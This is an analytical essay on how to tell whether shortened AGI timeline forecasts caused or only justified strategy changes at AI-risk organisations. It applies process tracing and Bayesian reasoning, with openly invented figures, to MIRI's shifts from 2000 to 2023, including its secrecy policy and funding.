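Forecasts that rule out deliberate slowdowns, such as those in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), are a good starting point for judging a campaign to slow AI down. A forecast that already allowed for a slowdown would count part of the campaign's possible success in advance. Judging the 15-year research program requires a forecast that allows for slowdowns, because the program benefits from any delay, whoever causes it. A forecast that assumes full speed makes the program look less likely to finish than it is.

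### One forecast, several strategies

Suppose several groups accept the nine-year median. One thinks alignment is tractable enough that an intensive four-year research project has a 0.3 chance of success. With a 0.735 chance that AGI takes longer than four years, the project is worth 0.22, far more than the campaign. Leike expressed this kind of optimism when he told AXRP that alignment seemed "actually very tractable" and that there were many good ideas to test. For a group that agrees, a short timeline is a reason to do research faster.

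Another group thinks research has only a 0.02 chance of success, however long it continues. It prefers even the original campaign, which has a 0.05 chance, and still would if AGI were a century away. A forecast could affect how urgently this group campaigns, but it could not be the group's reason for preferring campaigning to research.

People within one organization can differ on whether timelines affect the plan. In the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the commenter Wei Dai quoted Yudkowsky as no longer believing that civilization as it stands would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. On that view, whether AGI is ten or forty years away makes little difference to how the strategies rank. A commenter from MIRI wrote that they would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment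 in time. Yudkowsky and the MIRI commenter could support the same campaign, but a longer forecast would give only the MIRI commenter a reason to reconsider it.

Elmore makes a broader claim about her own strategy, that a pause makes sense under a wide range of timelines. If she is right, a new forecast cannot explain why someone supports a pause. Several people who replied to her argued that timelines still matter for campaigning, because they affect how fast to spend money and whether the current US administration will make the key decisions. A forecast could then change the timing or scale of a campaign without changing the choice to support a pause.

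A third kind of group helps other people choose what to work on, rather than doing research or campaigning itself. The nine-year median could be a reason for such a group to narrow its focus. Todd, replying to Elmore, wrote that general movement building had become less attractive relative to direct work on AI because timelines shortened between 2022 and 2024. He also thought that many people should still build skills and organizations for the 2030s, because this could increase their influence about tenfold and easily make up for the risk of being too late. Even for this kind of group, the forecast is a reason to narrow focus only if the broad work takes longer to produce results or matters less once AGI arrives.

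### Questions to ask about an announcement

When an organization cites a shorter timeline, a reader can rebuild the decision by asking:

- What would the organization have done with its old forecast? Without a definite alternative, there is nothing to compare.
- How long does each option take, and how much is it worth if AGI arrives before it is finished? If the new strategy is as slow as the old one, a shorter timeline alone is a poor reason to switch.
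- How likely is each option to succeed if it gets enough time? If the leaders think the old strategy would fail even with fifty years, the forecast did not make it worse than the alternative.
- At what date would the two options tie, and did the forecast cross it? The answer may depend on the chance of a late arrival as well as on the median.
- What else changed at about the same time? The reader should repeat the comparison with the old forecast and the new circumstances, then with the new forecast and the old circumstances.
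- Is the date a forecast or a planning date? If it is a planning date, the organization may have changed its view of where it can help most. If it is a forecast, the reader needs to know which threshold it uses and whether it assumes that nobody slows development down.

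## Choosing evidence that separates a cause from a justification

A forecast that could explain a group's change of plan may have played no part in it. Political scientists face this problem whenever they try to explain a single decision, and many use a method called process tracing. They list the possible explanations, work out what evidence each would have left, and look for that evidence.

Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, adapts the method to cases where the suspected cause is a belief. An investigator has to show that the decision-makers held the belief, that they applied it to this decision, and that they did not hold it merely because of their circumstances. For the invented group, this means showing that its leaders expected AGI within about nine years, that this expectation led them to switch from research to advising, and that they had not persuaded themselves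 of it because donors wanted policy work. An announcement that cites the forecast is some evidence for the first point and very little for the other two.

### Before reading the evidence

A reader should first date the decision, because a forecast can't have caused a decision that came before it. Suppose a group announced in June that it was moving from research to policy. It had last advertised for a researcher the previous September, then advertised for a policy specialist in January and approved a new budget at a March board meeting. Its leaders had probably decided by January, in which case a forecast they first read in April wasn't the cause. Real decisions can take much longer. MIRI made policy and communications its top focus "after several years of reorienting", according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

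When a decision took that long, it helps to find out when people stopped considering the alternative. Jacobs did this for Britain's 1925 pension scheme. Ministers first designed a scheme that would build up a fund to pay future pensions. A committee of civil servants rejected it because they didn't trust politicians to leave the money alone, and Jacobs found no sign that anyone in office considered it again. Paying pensions out of current taxes was likely to win more votes, but the politicians who needed those votes had proposed the fund. Jacobs concluded that the sequence fits the civil servants' beliefs much better than electoral motives. If the invented group stopped considering research in November, the views of a director who arrived in February don't explain why.

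The reader then needs the organization's own forecasts for the same threshold from before, during and after the decision, taken from dated documents where possible. In *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been. 58% of the later accounts disagreed with the earlier ones. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) reexamined the study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and thought the problem less serious, provided that researchers measure recollections reliably. But Golden's executives only had to remember what their strategy had been, which is probably easier than remembering why they chose it.

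The next step is to list rival explanations. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, insist that these be concrete, because "the forecast wasn't the cause" could be true in many ways. In their example, a suspect's glove found at a murder scene is strong evidence of guilt if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the only other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it.

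For organizations that work on AI risk, the obvious rival explanations are failed research, money, new leadership, public mood and competition for staff. New leadership is a possible explanation in at least two of the real cases. MIRI changed its chief executive at the same time as its strategy. 80,000 Hours appointed a new chief executive in January 2024, and in April 2025 it left its parent organization for two new entities with their own boards. The timing doesn't show that these changes affected either organization's strategy.

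Rival explanations can also be true together. Collier treated them as mutually exclusive in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), but he added a note in 2019 recommending a wider view. Researchers can list the mixtures as separate explanations, such as "mainly the forecast", "mainly failed research" and "both about equally". If a new rival turns up later, Fairfield and Charman advise starting again with the longer list.

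Finally, the reader should write down what each explanation predicts. For the invented group, the predictions might look like this:

| Possible main cause | What a reader would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Shorter forecast | Leaders shortened their own forecasts before deciding; they ended slow projects and kept quick ones |
| Failed research | Poor results or internal criticism came first; leaders ended quick projects in the same program too |
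| Money | A shortfall or a major donor's change of priorities came first; the new work is what donors had begun to fund |
| New leadership | The new leader had argued for the strategy before taking the job |
| Public mood | Press or government interest jumped first; groups with long timelines made the same move |
| Competition for staff | Resignations and failed hires came first; the cuts fell where people had left |

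Readers should decide what behavior would show that the forecast was irrelevant before they look at the evidence. Someone who starts with the announcement can fit almost anything to it afterwards. If the forecast lengthens, they can call the organization prudent for keeping the new strategy or responsive for dropping it, so no behavior could show that the forecast was irrelevant.

The first row includes a prediction that the others mostly lack. A shorter forecast weakens the case for slow projects more than for quick ones, so it should affect which projects an organization keeps as well as how many. Jacobs recommends looking for such detailed predictions because rival explanations are less likely to share them. He also warns that an investigator who looks for too narrow a prediction can miss a belief that influenced the decision in some other way.

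### Four kinds of test

Some predictions are much more useful than others. Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, grades them on two scales. A prediction is certain to the extent that it must hold if the explanation is true, and unique to the extent that it doesn't follow from any other explanation. Combining the two scales gives four tests.

A straw-in-the-wind test uses a prediction that is neither certain nor unique. If the forecast caused the hypothetical group's strategy change, the group's leaders would probably cite it in their announcement, but they might well cite it even if something else caused the change. Van Evera regrets that most predictions investigators work with are of this kind.

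A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in town on the day of the murder. Being elsewhere proves innocence, though being in town doesn't prove guilt. Similarly, if short timelines caused a strategy change, the leaders must have shortened their own forecasts before they decided. That explanation fails for the hypothetical director who chose advising in March and read the forecast in May, unless he had shortened his timeline before March for some other reason.

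A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be unlikely unless the hypothesis were true, but that could be missing even if it is true. Suppose the group's minutes show that its leaders compared research with advising in October and chose research, then repeated the comparison in December with only the forecast changed and chose advising. Those minutes would be hard to explain unless the forecast had caused the switch. But few groups keep such detailed minutes, so failing to find them is only weak evidence that the forecast wasn't the cause.

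A doubly decisive test would settle the question either way. Van Evera's example is a security camera that films bank robbers' faces. The nearest equivalent here would be recordings of every conversation in which the leaders discussed the move. Even these might not be enough because, as Jacobs points out, people seldom say what everyone in the room already believes.

The categories depend on the investigator's assumptions. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which one murder suspect is a timid man and the victim died from a savage blow. Readers will rule him out if they think a timid man could never strike such a blow, but not if they think it merely unlikely.

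### Working out how much each piece of evidence counts

Fairfield and Charman would drop the four categories because evidence supports an explanation to a greater or lesser degree, and pass-or-fail tests hide this. They prefer likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by this ratio.

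Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the forecast caused the invented group's move and that its leaders used it to justify a choice made for other reasons. The reader then learns that the announcement cites a shorter timeline, and judges that the leaders would have cited it with probability 0.9 if it was the cause and 0.7 if it was a justification. The odds that the forecast was the cause become 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29 to 1, so its probability rises from 50% to 1.29/2.29, or about 56%.

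The table adds two more pieces of evidence. All the inputs are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if cause | Probability if justification | Likelihood ratio | Updated probability of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement cites a shorter timeline | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 56% |
| Group keeps its plan after the forecast lengthens | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 46% |
| Group had made a dated commitment to switch if timelines shortened | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 84% |

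The commitment is the strongest evidence that a forecast caused the strategy change. Most groups that act on a forecast would never have made one, but groups that merely use a forecast as an excuse would be even less likely to.

With the same inputs and a starting probability of 50%, an announcement that left out timelines would lower the probability to 25%, because only 10% of groups that acted on a forecast would omit them, compared with 30% of other groups. An announcement that mentioned timelines would raise it by only six points. A missing commitment would lower it only to 42%.

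The final probability depends heavily on the smallest input. A founder who had wanted to work with governments for years might have written the commitment expecting timelines to shorten soon. If that possibility makes the commitment three times as likely under justification, at 0.15 instead of 0.05, the final probability falls from 84% to 63%. A reader who kept the original inputs but started out thinking justification three times as likely as cause would also end at 63%.

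Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. If the reader already knew whether the forecast was the cause, learning about the commitment would not change how likely the group was to mention timelines in its announcement. That assumption is probably false, because a group that had publicly promised to switch if timelines shortened would almost have to cite them when it switched, whatever its real reason. If the mention therefore adds no further evidence, the final probability is 80%.

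The error is small here because the mention was weak evidence, but it can be much larger when a reader counts the same story several times. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who repeats what a newspaper reported months earlier and may have just read the article. Five employees who give the same explanation as their employer's announcement may likewise add little evidence beyond the announcement itself.

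Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, where each tenfold increase in the likelihood ratio adds 10. Mentioning a timeline adds about 1 decibel, which the statistician I. J. Good thought was the smallest change in belief that people can reliably quantify. All three pieces of evidence together add up to about 7. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating about 30 decibels, a likelihood ratio of 1,000, as decisive, so 84% is a modest result by that standard.

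One objection is that nobody knows these probabilities, and Fairfield and Charman agree that assigning them in research of this kind is partly arbitrary. Bennett (2022) replies in *A Seminal Achievement* that investigators have to make these judgments anyway, and that using numbers makes them visible. Two people who disagree about the invented group can at least find out that they disagree about how often a founder would write such a commitment for show.

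### Ranking the evidence

Dated, specific commitments made in advance are the best evidence for separating a cause from a justification. When 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy, it said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. A reader, untanglerfish, asked it to go further and publicly promise to return to its old focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. It would be easy to check whether the organization kept such a promise, whereas almost anything it did later would be compatible with a general willingness to change course if the evidence changes.

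Behavior when the forecast moves comes second, although it is much more informative when the organization changes its plan than when it doesn't.

Admissions against interest come next. *Why did they do that?* (O'Mahoney, 2015) gives the example of the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V, who publicly justified a war against two Protestant states by accusing them of breaking the peace, but told his sister in a letter that this was a pretext and that the war was about religion. For an AI risk organization, the embarrassing admission would usually be that its research had failed or that its donors had lost interest, so this kind of evidence is more likely to support a rival explanation than to support the forecast as the cause.

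Private records from the time of the decision rank fourth, and scholars disagree about how far to trust them. Jacobs generally prefers them to public statements, because officials who are trying to solve a problem together have reason to speak frankly. O'Mahoney replies that people have motives to mislead private audiences too, and that an official might hide idealistic motives in a memo to look hard-headed. He also cites a comparison of President Kennedy's public speeches with secret recordings of his meetings in 1962, in which the political beliefs were strikingly similar. O'Mahoney is right that privacy alone doesn't make a document honest. The main advantage of a memo from the time is that its writer didn't know what the organization would later need to explain.

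Sworn testimony, such as witnesses gave in the 2026 trial involving OpenAI, carries penalties for lying, and opposing lawyers can challenge it. But witnesses usually testify years after the decision, so the problems Golden found with executives' memories apply. They are probably more reliable about who attended a meeting than about what persuaded them there.

Budgets and hiring are excellent evidence of whether and when a strategy changed. They rank low here because a group that moves its money from research to advising will have similar financial records whatever its reason. The main exception is when the cuts follow a pattern, such as ending only the slow projects.

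Announcements and later interviews that repeat them rank last as evidence. They still show which reason the organization claims, and readers can use them to hold it to that reason afterwards.

O'Mahoney recommends choosing the reason that best fits what people said to different audiences, what they did and what their situation gave them an incentive to do. No single piece of evidence has to be decisive. Agreement between a memo, a pattern of cuts and a dated forecast is stronger evidence than three statements from the same director.

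### The reversal test

If an organization adopted a strategy because a forecast shortened, it should reconsider the strategy when the forecast lengthens. Under the table's assumptions, 40% of groups that had acted on the forecast would then drop their plan, compared with 10% of other groups. If the probability that the forecast caused the strategy starts at 50%, dropping the plan would raise it to 80%, while keeping the plan would lower it only to 40%.

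If a group keeps its new plan after its timelines lengthen, that is only weak evidence that the forecast was a justification, because the group may have other reasons not to switch back. Suppose the invented group moved when its median fell to nine years, choosing the campaign that needs five years and succeeds with probability 0.10. Its median then rises to 12 years. On the original figures, research would again be the better option, at 0.084 against 0.075 for the campaign. But the group has dismissed its researchers and would need three years to rebuild the team, so research would now take 18 years and be worth only 0.071. The leaders should carry on campaigning, even though the forecast caused the original move. Leaders may also stay because of the sunk-cost fallacy, unwilling to write off what they have already spent. An outsider will find it difficult to tell which of these reasons kept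 them there.

A plan can also remain the best option across a wide range of forecasts. The campaign that took no time and was worth 0.08 beat research at any median below about 11.3 years, so a group that adopted it with a median of nine years would have no reason to drop it if the median rose to 11. The test is informative only if the forecast lengthens past the point where the two options are equally good.

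A changed forecast also has to last long enough for someone to act on it. The lengthening in 2025 that Wiblin described reversed within months, so an organization that waited to see whether it would last may have been sensible. It is therefore better to look for signs that an organization reconsidered its strategy than for a reversal. If a board put the strategy back on its agenda and asked someone to redo the comparison, the forecast was probably still affecting its decisions, even if the plan stayed the same.

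### Common mistakes

An event that happens after an organization decides to change strategy but before it announces the change, such as the release of an impressive chatbot, may affect only how the organization explains the decision. Readers often treat the announcement date as the decision date, so the event looks to them like a possible cause.

Another mistake is to quote an organization's current web page as if it were the original. 80,000 Hours, for example, has replaced the original date of 2030 in the announcement on its site. Readers who want the original forecast should look for an archived copy or a version posted elsewhere.

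A leader's view may also differ from the rest of the organization's. MIRI's 2017 announcement described the shorter timelines as the view of its senior staff, so it doesn't show what everyone else thought. Disagreement inside an organization can be useful evidence. Jacobs describes a study of Soviet and Russian military interventions that compared soldiers who had fought in Afghanistan with those who had not. The army as a whole stood to gain resources from new wars, but veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan were among the fiercest opponents within the military of the later war in Chechnya. This suggests that beliefs formed by experience mattered as well as the army's interests. In the invented group, a reader could check whether the move's supporters were the people whose timelines had shortened or the people whose jobs it would improve.

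## MIRI's shorter timelines of 2017 and its failed research programme

MIRI had changed direction several times before 2017, and the reasons it gave for those changes help show how much weight its 2017 reason deserves. If its leaders had always said that AGI was getting closer, their saying so again would mean very little.

### Changes of direction before 2017

A few months before MIRI was founded, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed in *The Plan to Singularity* to build an AI that could improve itself until it was smarter than any human. His target was 2010, or preferably 2005. He wrote that 2010 was the probable deadline for getting there before nanotechnology could destroy humanity, not the most likely date.

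By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added a note calling much of the plan obsolete. He had meant to rely on open-source volunteers and a whole new AI industry, but now he expected a private research team to do the job, because he thought he understood the design better and would need fewer resources. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2001), *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he gave much the same reason for expecting the AI sooner. He believed he had worked out how to build it himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the necessary computing power by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. His new idea about the design seems to have led to both the earlier date and the new plan.

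MIRI turned to alignment around 2003 after Yudkowsky changed his mind about intelligence and morality, a change unrelated to AI timelines. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the organization mainly built up communities interested in existential risk and in clear reasoning from about 2006 to 2012. The update covers this period in one sentence and gives no reason for the choice, so its omission of timelines is weak evidence that they played no part.

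MIRI explained its 2013 change much more fully. After dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) cut its public outreach and moved to mathematical research. MIRI reasoned that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were taking up the outreach with more prestige than it had, and that mathematicians would work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they cared about AI risk. It mentioned timelines once, when it listed "AI timelines agnosticism" among the assumptions that made it hard to interest academics in its more speculative work.

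MIRI's leaders gave similar reasons in October 2013 to a small group of outsiders who doubted the strategy. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, says that nobody else was going to start the technical work and that it attracted stronger thinkers than strategy research did. Yudkowsky says that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem on its own. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) gives other reasons for staying on the same course, namely that the research was going well and that other groups' outreach had succeeded. None of these reasons depends on AGI having moved closer.

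MIRI therefore did not usually explain its decisions by saying that AGI was nearer, which makes its 2017 explanation somewhat better evidence than the same explanation from a group that always gave it. It is only somewhat better because fewer people would have believed this explanation before AlphaGo, so it would have been a poor excuse then. MIRI had also changed course every few years without a new forecast, and could easily have done so again in 2017.

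### The April 2017 announcement

In August 2016, MIRI had planned to continue its mathematical work, known as agent foundations, and to start a second agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems. Eight months later, MIRI announced that its senior staff now thought early AGI more likely than before. It listed four kinds of evidence:

- AI research was visibly more exciting and better funded, so more talented people would probably enter it.
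- Scholars were taking AGI more seriously, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had made it their stated goal.
- Research groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability.
- AlphaGo had beaten top Go players without any major new concept, which suggested that AI needed fewer breakthroughs to rival people elsewhere.

MIRI's researchers had no consensus on timelines. They had moderately raised the probability they assigned to AGI before 2035, but their combined estimate still left a medium-to-high probability that it would not arrive by then.

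MIRI concluded that if AGI was coming sooner, fewer important new groups would have time to enter the field, so the existing leaders would have more influence and MIRI's relationships with them would matter more. It also concluded that its research priorities had to change, partly because slow work might not produce results in time and partly because an early AGI would probably have more in common with current machine learning.

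MIRI then added that it had already been moving in both directions "for various reasons" and was now doing so more quickly and confidently. By its own account, the forecast affected the speed and scale of the change, not the choice of direction. The admission is fairly credible, since an organization trying to impress donors with its urgency would have had reason to leave it out.

Older documents support it too. MIRI had been cutting back broad outreach since 2013. In 2017 it gave the example of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research paper that prompted it to spend less time on the AI community at large and more on researchers it already knew at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. This reason concerned who had become interested in safety, and it would hold whenever AGI arrived. MIRI (2017) also recalled that in 2015 it had discussed running several research programs at once when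 it could support a larger team.

The forecast may still have mattered. Some of the earlier drift may have come from the same gradual rethinking, since the researchers were comparing their views with those they had held a year or two before. Since the previous year, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had also handed over much of his management and communications work so that he could do more research. A belief that time was short could explain that change, but so could a preference for research.

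It is hard to attribute MIRI's case for closer ties with DeepMind and OpenAI to its shorter timelines. Three of MIRI's four kinds of evidence concern money, attention and profit. If rich companies were openly trying to build AGI, MIRI had good reason to get to know them even if they were forty years from succeeding.

The research priorities are a better test, because MIRI had said in advance how shorter timelines would shift them. Giving more weight to the possibility that AGI would resemble current machine learning should have meant more work on aligning such systems. But MIRI (2018) reported that during 2017 it had reduced its focus on its agenda for this work, less than two years after announcing it. The work had looked less tractable than the alternatives, and the researchers doing it had left for other projects. The departures partly excuse the change, since MIRI couldn't easily continue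 the agenda without the people who understood it.

The most ambitious aim of MIRI's new research was to find entirely new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than systems trained by gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern machine learning. Benya Fallenstein, one of the program's originators, had begun a forerunner around 2015. MIRI had long believed that systems like today's would be too opaque to align, and this belief explains the content of the new program much better than the forecast of shorter timelines does. The forecast does fit the way MIRI organized the work. MIRI could speed up the new research by hiring good software engineers, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

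### Keeping results private by default

MIRI said in April 2017 that it would keep the exploratory research private until at least the end of that year. By November 2018 it had made this a general rule, keeping results inside the organization unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained the rule by describing the research's purpose, which he called "deconfusion". This means making people able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity in ways that students today need not be, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. Soares thought researchers were still similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

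The first reason he listed for secrecy was that MIRI was in a hurry. Not all of his other reasons get stronger as AGI gets closer.

| Reason for keeping results private | Effect of a shorter timeline |
|---|---|
| Writing for outsiders takes time away from research | Stronger |
| Researchers think more freely when nobody outside will see the result | Stronger, because speed matters more |
| Results might help others build AGI | Weaker |
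| Half-finished ideas are of little use to outsiders | Little change |

MIRI worried about helping others build AGI because it didn't know what a theory of alignment would look like. The theory might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. In that case, MIRI should publish widely. Or it might resemble probability theory. An engineer can build a program that recognizes cats without thinking much about probability, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it heavily, so a theory like that could bring AGI closer.

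Soares pointed out that this danger matters less if timelines are short. If existing methods are already very close to AGI, there is no time for MIRI's ideas to influence how companies build it. But his colleagues still disagreed about timelines, and he was unwilling to adopt a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. Short timelines therefore don't explain the whole policy, since one of the main arguments for secrecy depended on AGI possibly being a long way off.

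The point about thinking freely came from researchers' experience. They had noticed themselves avoiding ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger, and they reported that their discussions ranged more widely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside. This freedom would be useful at any time, but more so to researchers who thought they had little time left.

MIRI's view of whether writing is worth the time seems to have shifted. In 2017 it said that the benefits of writing and of the resulting papers would often outweigh the time spent. In 2018 Soares listed faster progress without exposition among his main reasons, and compared MIRI's work at the time to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. When timelines are short, each month spent writing takes up a larger share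 of the time left for research. Delay also does more harm to everyone else, as Soares acknowledged, because the later MIRI releases an idea, the less time other people have to build on it.

He explained why MIRI had not done this sooner. Secrecy makes it harder to recruit, get outside criticism and persuade donors, and these drawbacks had put MIRI off for years. The policy had now become workable because outreach no longer seemed to be MIRI's strength and money was less scarce. By this account, the 2017 forecast was part of the motive, but better funding helped determine the timing, and MIRI might well have kept publishing if its income had still been at its 2015 level.

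### How the program ended

In the same 2018 article, Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to fail soon. A year later, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In December 2020, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the search for new foundations, the project he had been most excited about, had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main work.

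Soares wrote that MIRI abandoned the research programme partly because it was progressing too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. Since the field was working to a deadline, researchers on a project that was too slow would do better to drop it for something with a real chance of finishing in time.

He did not say that AGI had moved closer since 2017. What had changed was his estimate of the research. An unchanged deadline can still be a but-for cause of giving up, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a program succeeds with probability 0.2 if it gets enough time, and starting afresh on something else is worth 0.07. The exponential model from the earlier worked example gives the value of continuing:

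| Median arrival of AGI | Program needs 15 more years | Program needs 30 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years away | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 60 years away | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Starting over is better only if AGI is probably near and the current program is slow. Leaders who had always expected AGI in about 15 years would drop the program if they discovered that it needed 30 years instead of 15. If they had expected AGI in 60 years, the same discovery would not have been enough reason to drop it. This reasoning doesn't require the AGI forecast to change, whereas MIRI said in 2017 that its forecast had changed.

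Whether MIRI needed the deadline as a reason to stop depends on why the program failed, which Soares didn't know. He suggested that MIRI had carried out the work badly, that the problem was simply very hard, or that the underlying theory was wrong. More time might have helped in the first two cases, but if the theory was wrong, MIRI should have stopped even with a century to go. Many of the staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and a few stayed on to try to save the research. This suggests the deadline mattered, so a donor who expected AGI in 2080 could reasonably have asked MIRI to keep trying.

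The pandemic may have affected when MIRI gave up on its 2017 research. Many of its researchers spent 2020 living and working together in the countryside, and MIRI thought this led to quicker feedback and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was abandoning that research.

Failed research is the best-supported cause of MIRI's 2020 change, though the deadline also affected how much failure MIRI would tolerate. Soares included MIRI's own mistakes and a flawed theory in his list of possible explanations, which people looking for an excuse don't usually do. This is evidence against what a skeptic might suspect, that MIRI cited the deadline to soften the news by calling the project too slow instead of wrong. MIRI spent the next two years looking for another plan before it turned to policy.

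### The charge that short timelines were a scam

Jessica Taylor, who had been on MIRI's research team in 2017, published an essay in 2019 that called short AI timelines a scam. She didn't say she meant MIRI, and a MIRI employee who replied in a personal capacity couldn't tell whether she did. But MIRI had cited shorter timelines in public and then made most of its research secret, so the argument applied to it.

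Taylor argued that people who promise results soon raise more money than people who don't. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and which later received about 1.3 billion euros from the European Union. She thought fear of rivals worked in a similar way. During the Cold War, the US Air Force used false claims about a Soviet lead in missiles to justify building more of its own, and she saw a parallel in the argument that a responsible group must build AGI before somebody careless does.

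Secrecy made all of this harder to check. Taylor described telling a colleague about the claims of an unnamed AI organization, which the colleague called a really good lie because nobody could disprove them. Taylor also thought AI researchers habitually dismissed critics without answering them, by demanding that they propose a better method or keep their complaints within the field.

Near the end she conceded that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. She meant her account of the incentives to explain why people believed something she had already judged to be false. She had held that view while working at MIRI. In a 2021 discussion of her time there, a colleague remembered her arguing that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes and replying to her that confidence in a long timeline also needs evidence.

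The blogger Scott Alexander objected first to the word "scam", which he thought blurred the difference between lying and honestly reporting a conclusion affected by unconscious bias. Taylor answered that a pyramid scheme does the same damage whether or not the person running it knows it is one. They disagreed over how much the difference between persuasion and after-the-fact justification matters.

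Alexander's more damaging objection was that Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias toward long timelines. Other commenters suggested reasons for such a bias. AI researchers who remembered earlier collapses in funding feared that hype would cause another, so the respectable prediction was a distant date. A company could also say that AGI was far away but that its current products would transform business, which would attract investment without requiring it to think about the dangers of AGI.

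Alexander added that most people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, which were not selling AI. Someone replied that nonprofits and universities have their own incentive, because people seek their advice when a new technology sounds dangerous. Taylor accepted that some pressures favored longer timelines but thought the pressures toward short ones were having large effects. She cited as evidence a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

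Because there were incentives on both sides, a general argument can't settle what motivated a particular organization. Taylor's point about secrecy is stronger. The MIRI employee defended keeping some reasons private, arguing that if a researcher expects early AGI because two techniques happen to fit together, saying so might lead somebody to combine them. Another commenter answered that a group could still publish its probabilities and say how much they depended on reasons it wouldn't share. In 2017 MIRI had published some of its evidence and the direction of the change, but no probabilities that anyone could later check.

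Most readers who returned to the essay years later thought that events had contradicted it. One wrote that the people Taylor had considered deluded now looked very accurate. Another, who had taken part in the original discussion, said six years later that the enthusiasts had been right that AI was underrated, whatever their incentives.

They were right about the forecasts, and as of late 2026 MIRI's 2017 revision looks cautious. But MIRI could have used even an accurate forecast to justify a change it wanted anyway.

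### Did MIRI do it for the money?

If fundraising had been the motive, MIRI's accounts should show some sign of it. The figures below come from its own reports.

| Year | Budget or spending | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million | $1.58 million |
| 2016 | $1.75 million | $2.29 million |
| 2017 | Just under $2.1 million | $5.85 million |
| 2020 | Slightly over $7.4 million | About $6.4 million by December |

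At first sight, MIRI's finances fit Taylor's argument very well. During its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI warned that donors were giving less than usual, and it missed its initial target. Within months, it announced that AGI looked closer. Its income in 2017 was more than two and a half times its 2016 income, and by 2020 it was spending over four times as much as it had in 2016.

The details give less reason to suspect a financial motive. Late donations had rescued MIRI's 2016 fundraising, which ended about 45% above the 2015 total, so MIRI was not short of money when it made the announcement. Around 42% of its 2017 income came in cryptocurrency, during a boom that had made some of its supporters suddenly rich. Without those gifts it would have raised about $3.4 million, still about 50% more than in 2016, and some of that money may have come from donors alarmed by the new forecast. The largest identifiable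 part of the rise came from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, which gave $1.25 million in 2017 after giving $500,000 the year before. The accounts don't show why either kind of donor gave more.

MIRI does not seem to have expected the money. In April 2017 it planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million that year, and it later called its fundraising success unexpected. The secrecy rule that followed was also an odd way to please donors, because it left them with little to judge MIRI's work by.

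In 2020, MIRI told its supporters that its main project had failed. This is good evidence against a simple money motive, but weaker than it looks, because MIRI had already received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, more than two-thirds of its income to that point. A charity with one very large funder risks less by disappointing the public than one that relies on small donations, as long as the funder stays.

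Money probably helped MIRI carry out its new strategy but didn't motivate it. MIRI had wanted since 2015 to run more than one research program when it could afford a larger team. In 2018 Soares gave its improved finances as one of the reasons it could pursue the new directions alongside the old, and MIRI was trying to hire ten more researchers over two years. The windfall came too late to explain why MIRI's leaders announced a new direction in April 2017, but it helps explain how a set of preliminary ideas grew into the organization's largest project.

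## MIRI's move from alignment research to policy from 2023

MIRI gave up on its main research program in December 2020 with no replacement ready, and it did not settle on policy and public communication until 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its next major model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Either release could explain why MIRI turned to governments and the public, but both came too late to explain why it had cut back its research.

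| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 and 2021 | MIRI begins to scale back alignment research |
| April and June 2022 | Yudkowsky publishes two very pessimistic essays |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Yudkowsky appears on the podcast Bankless; MIRI tries out a new chief executive |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Yudkowsky calls for a worldwide halt in TIME |
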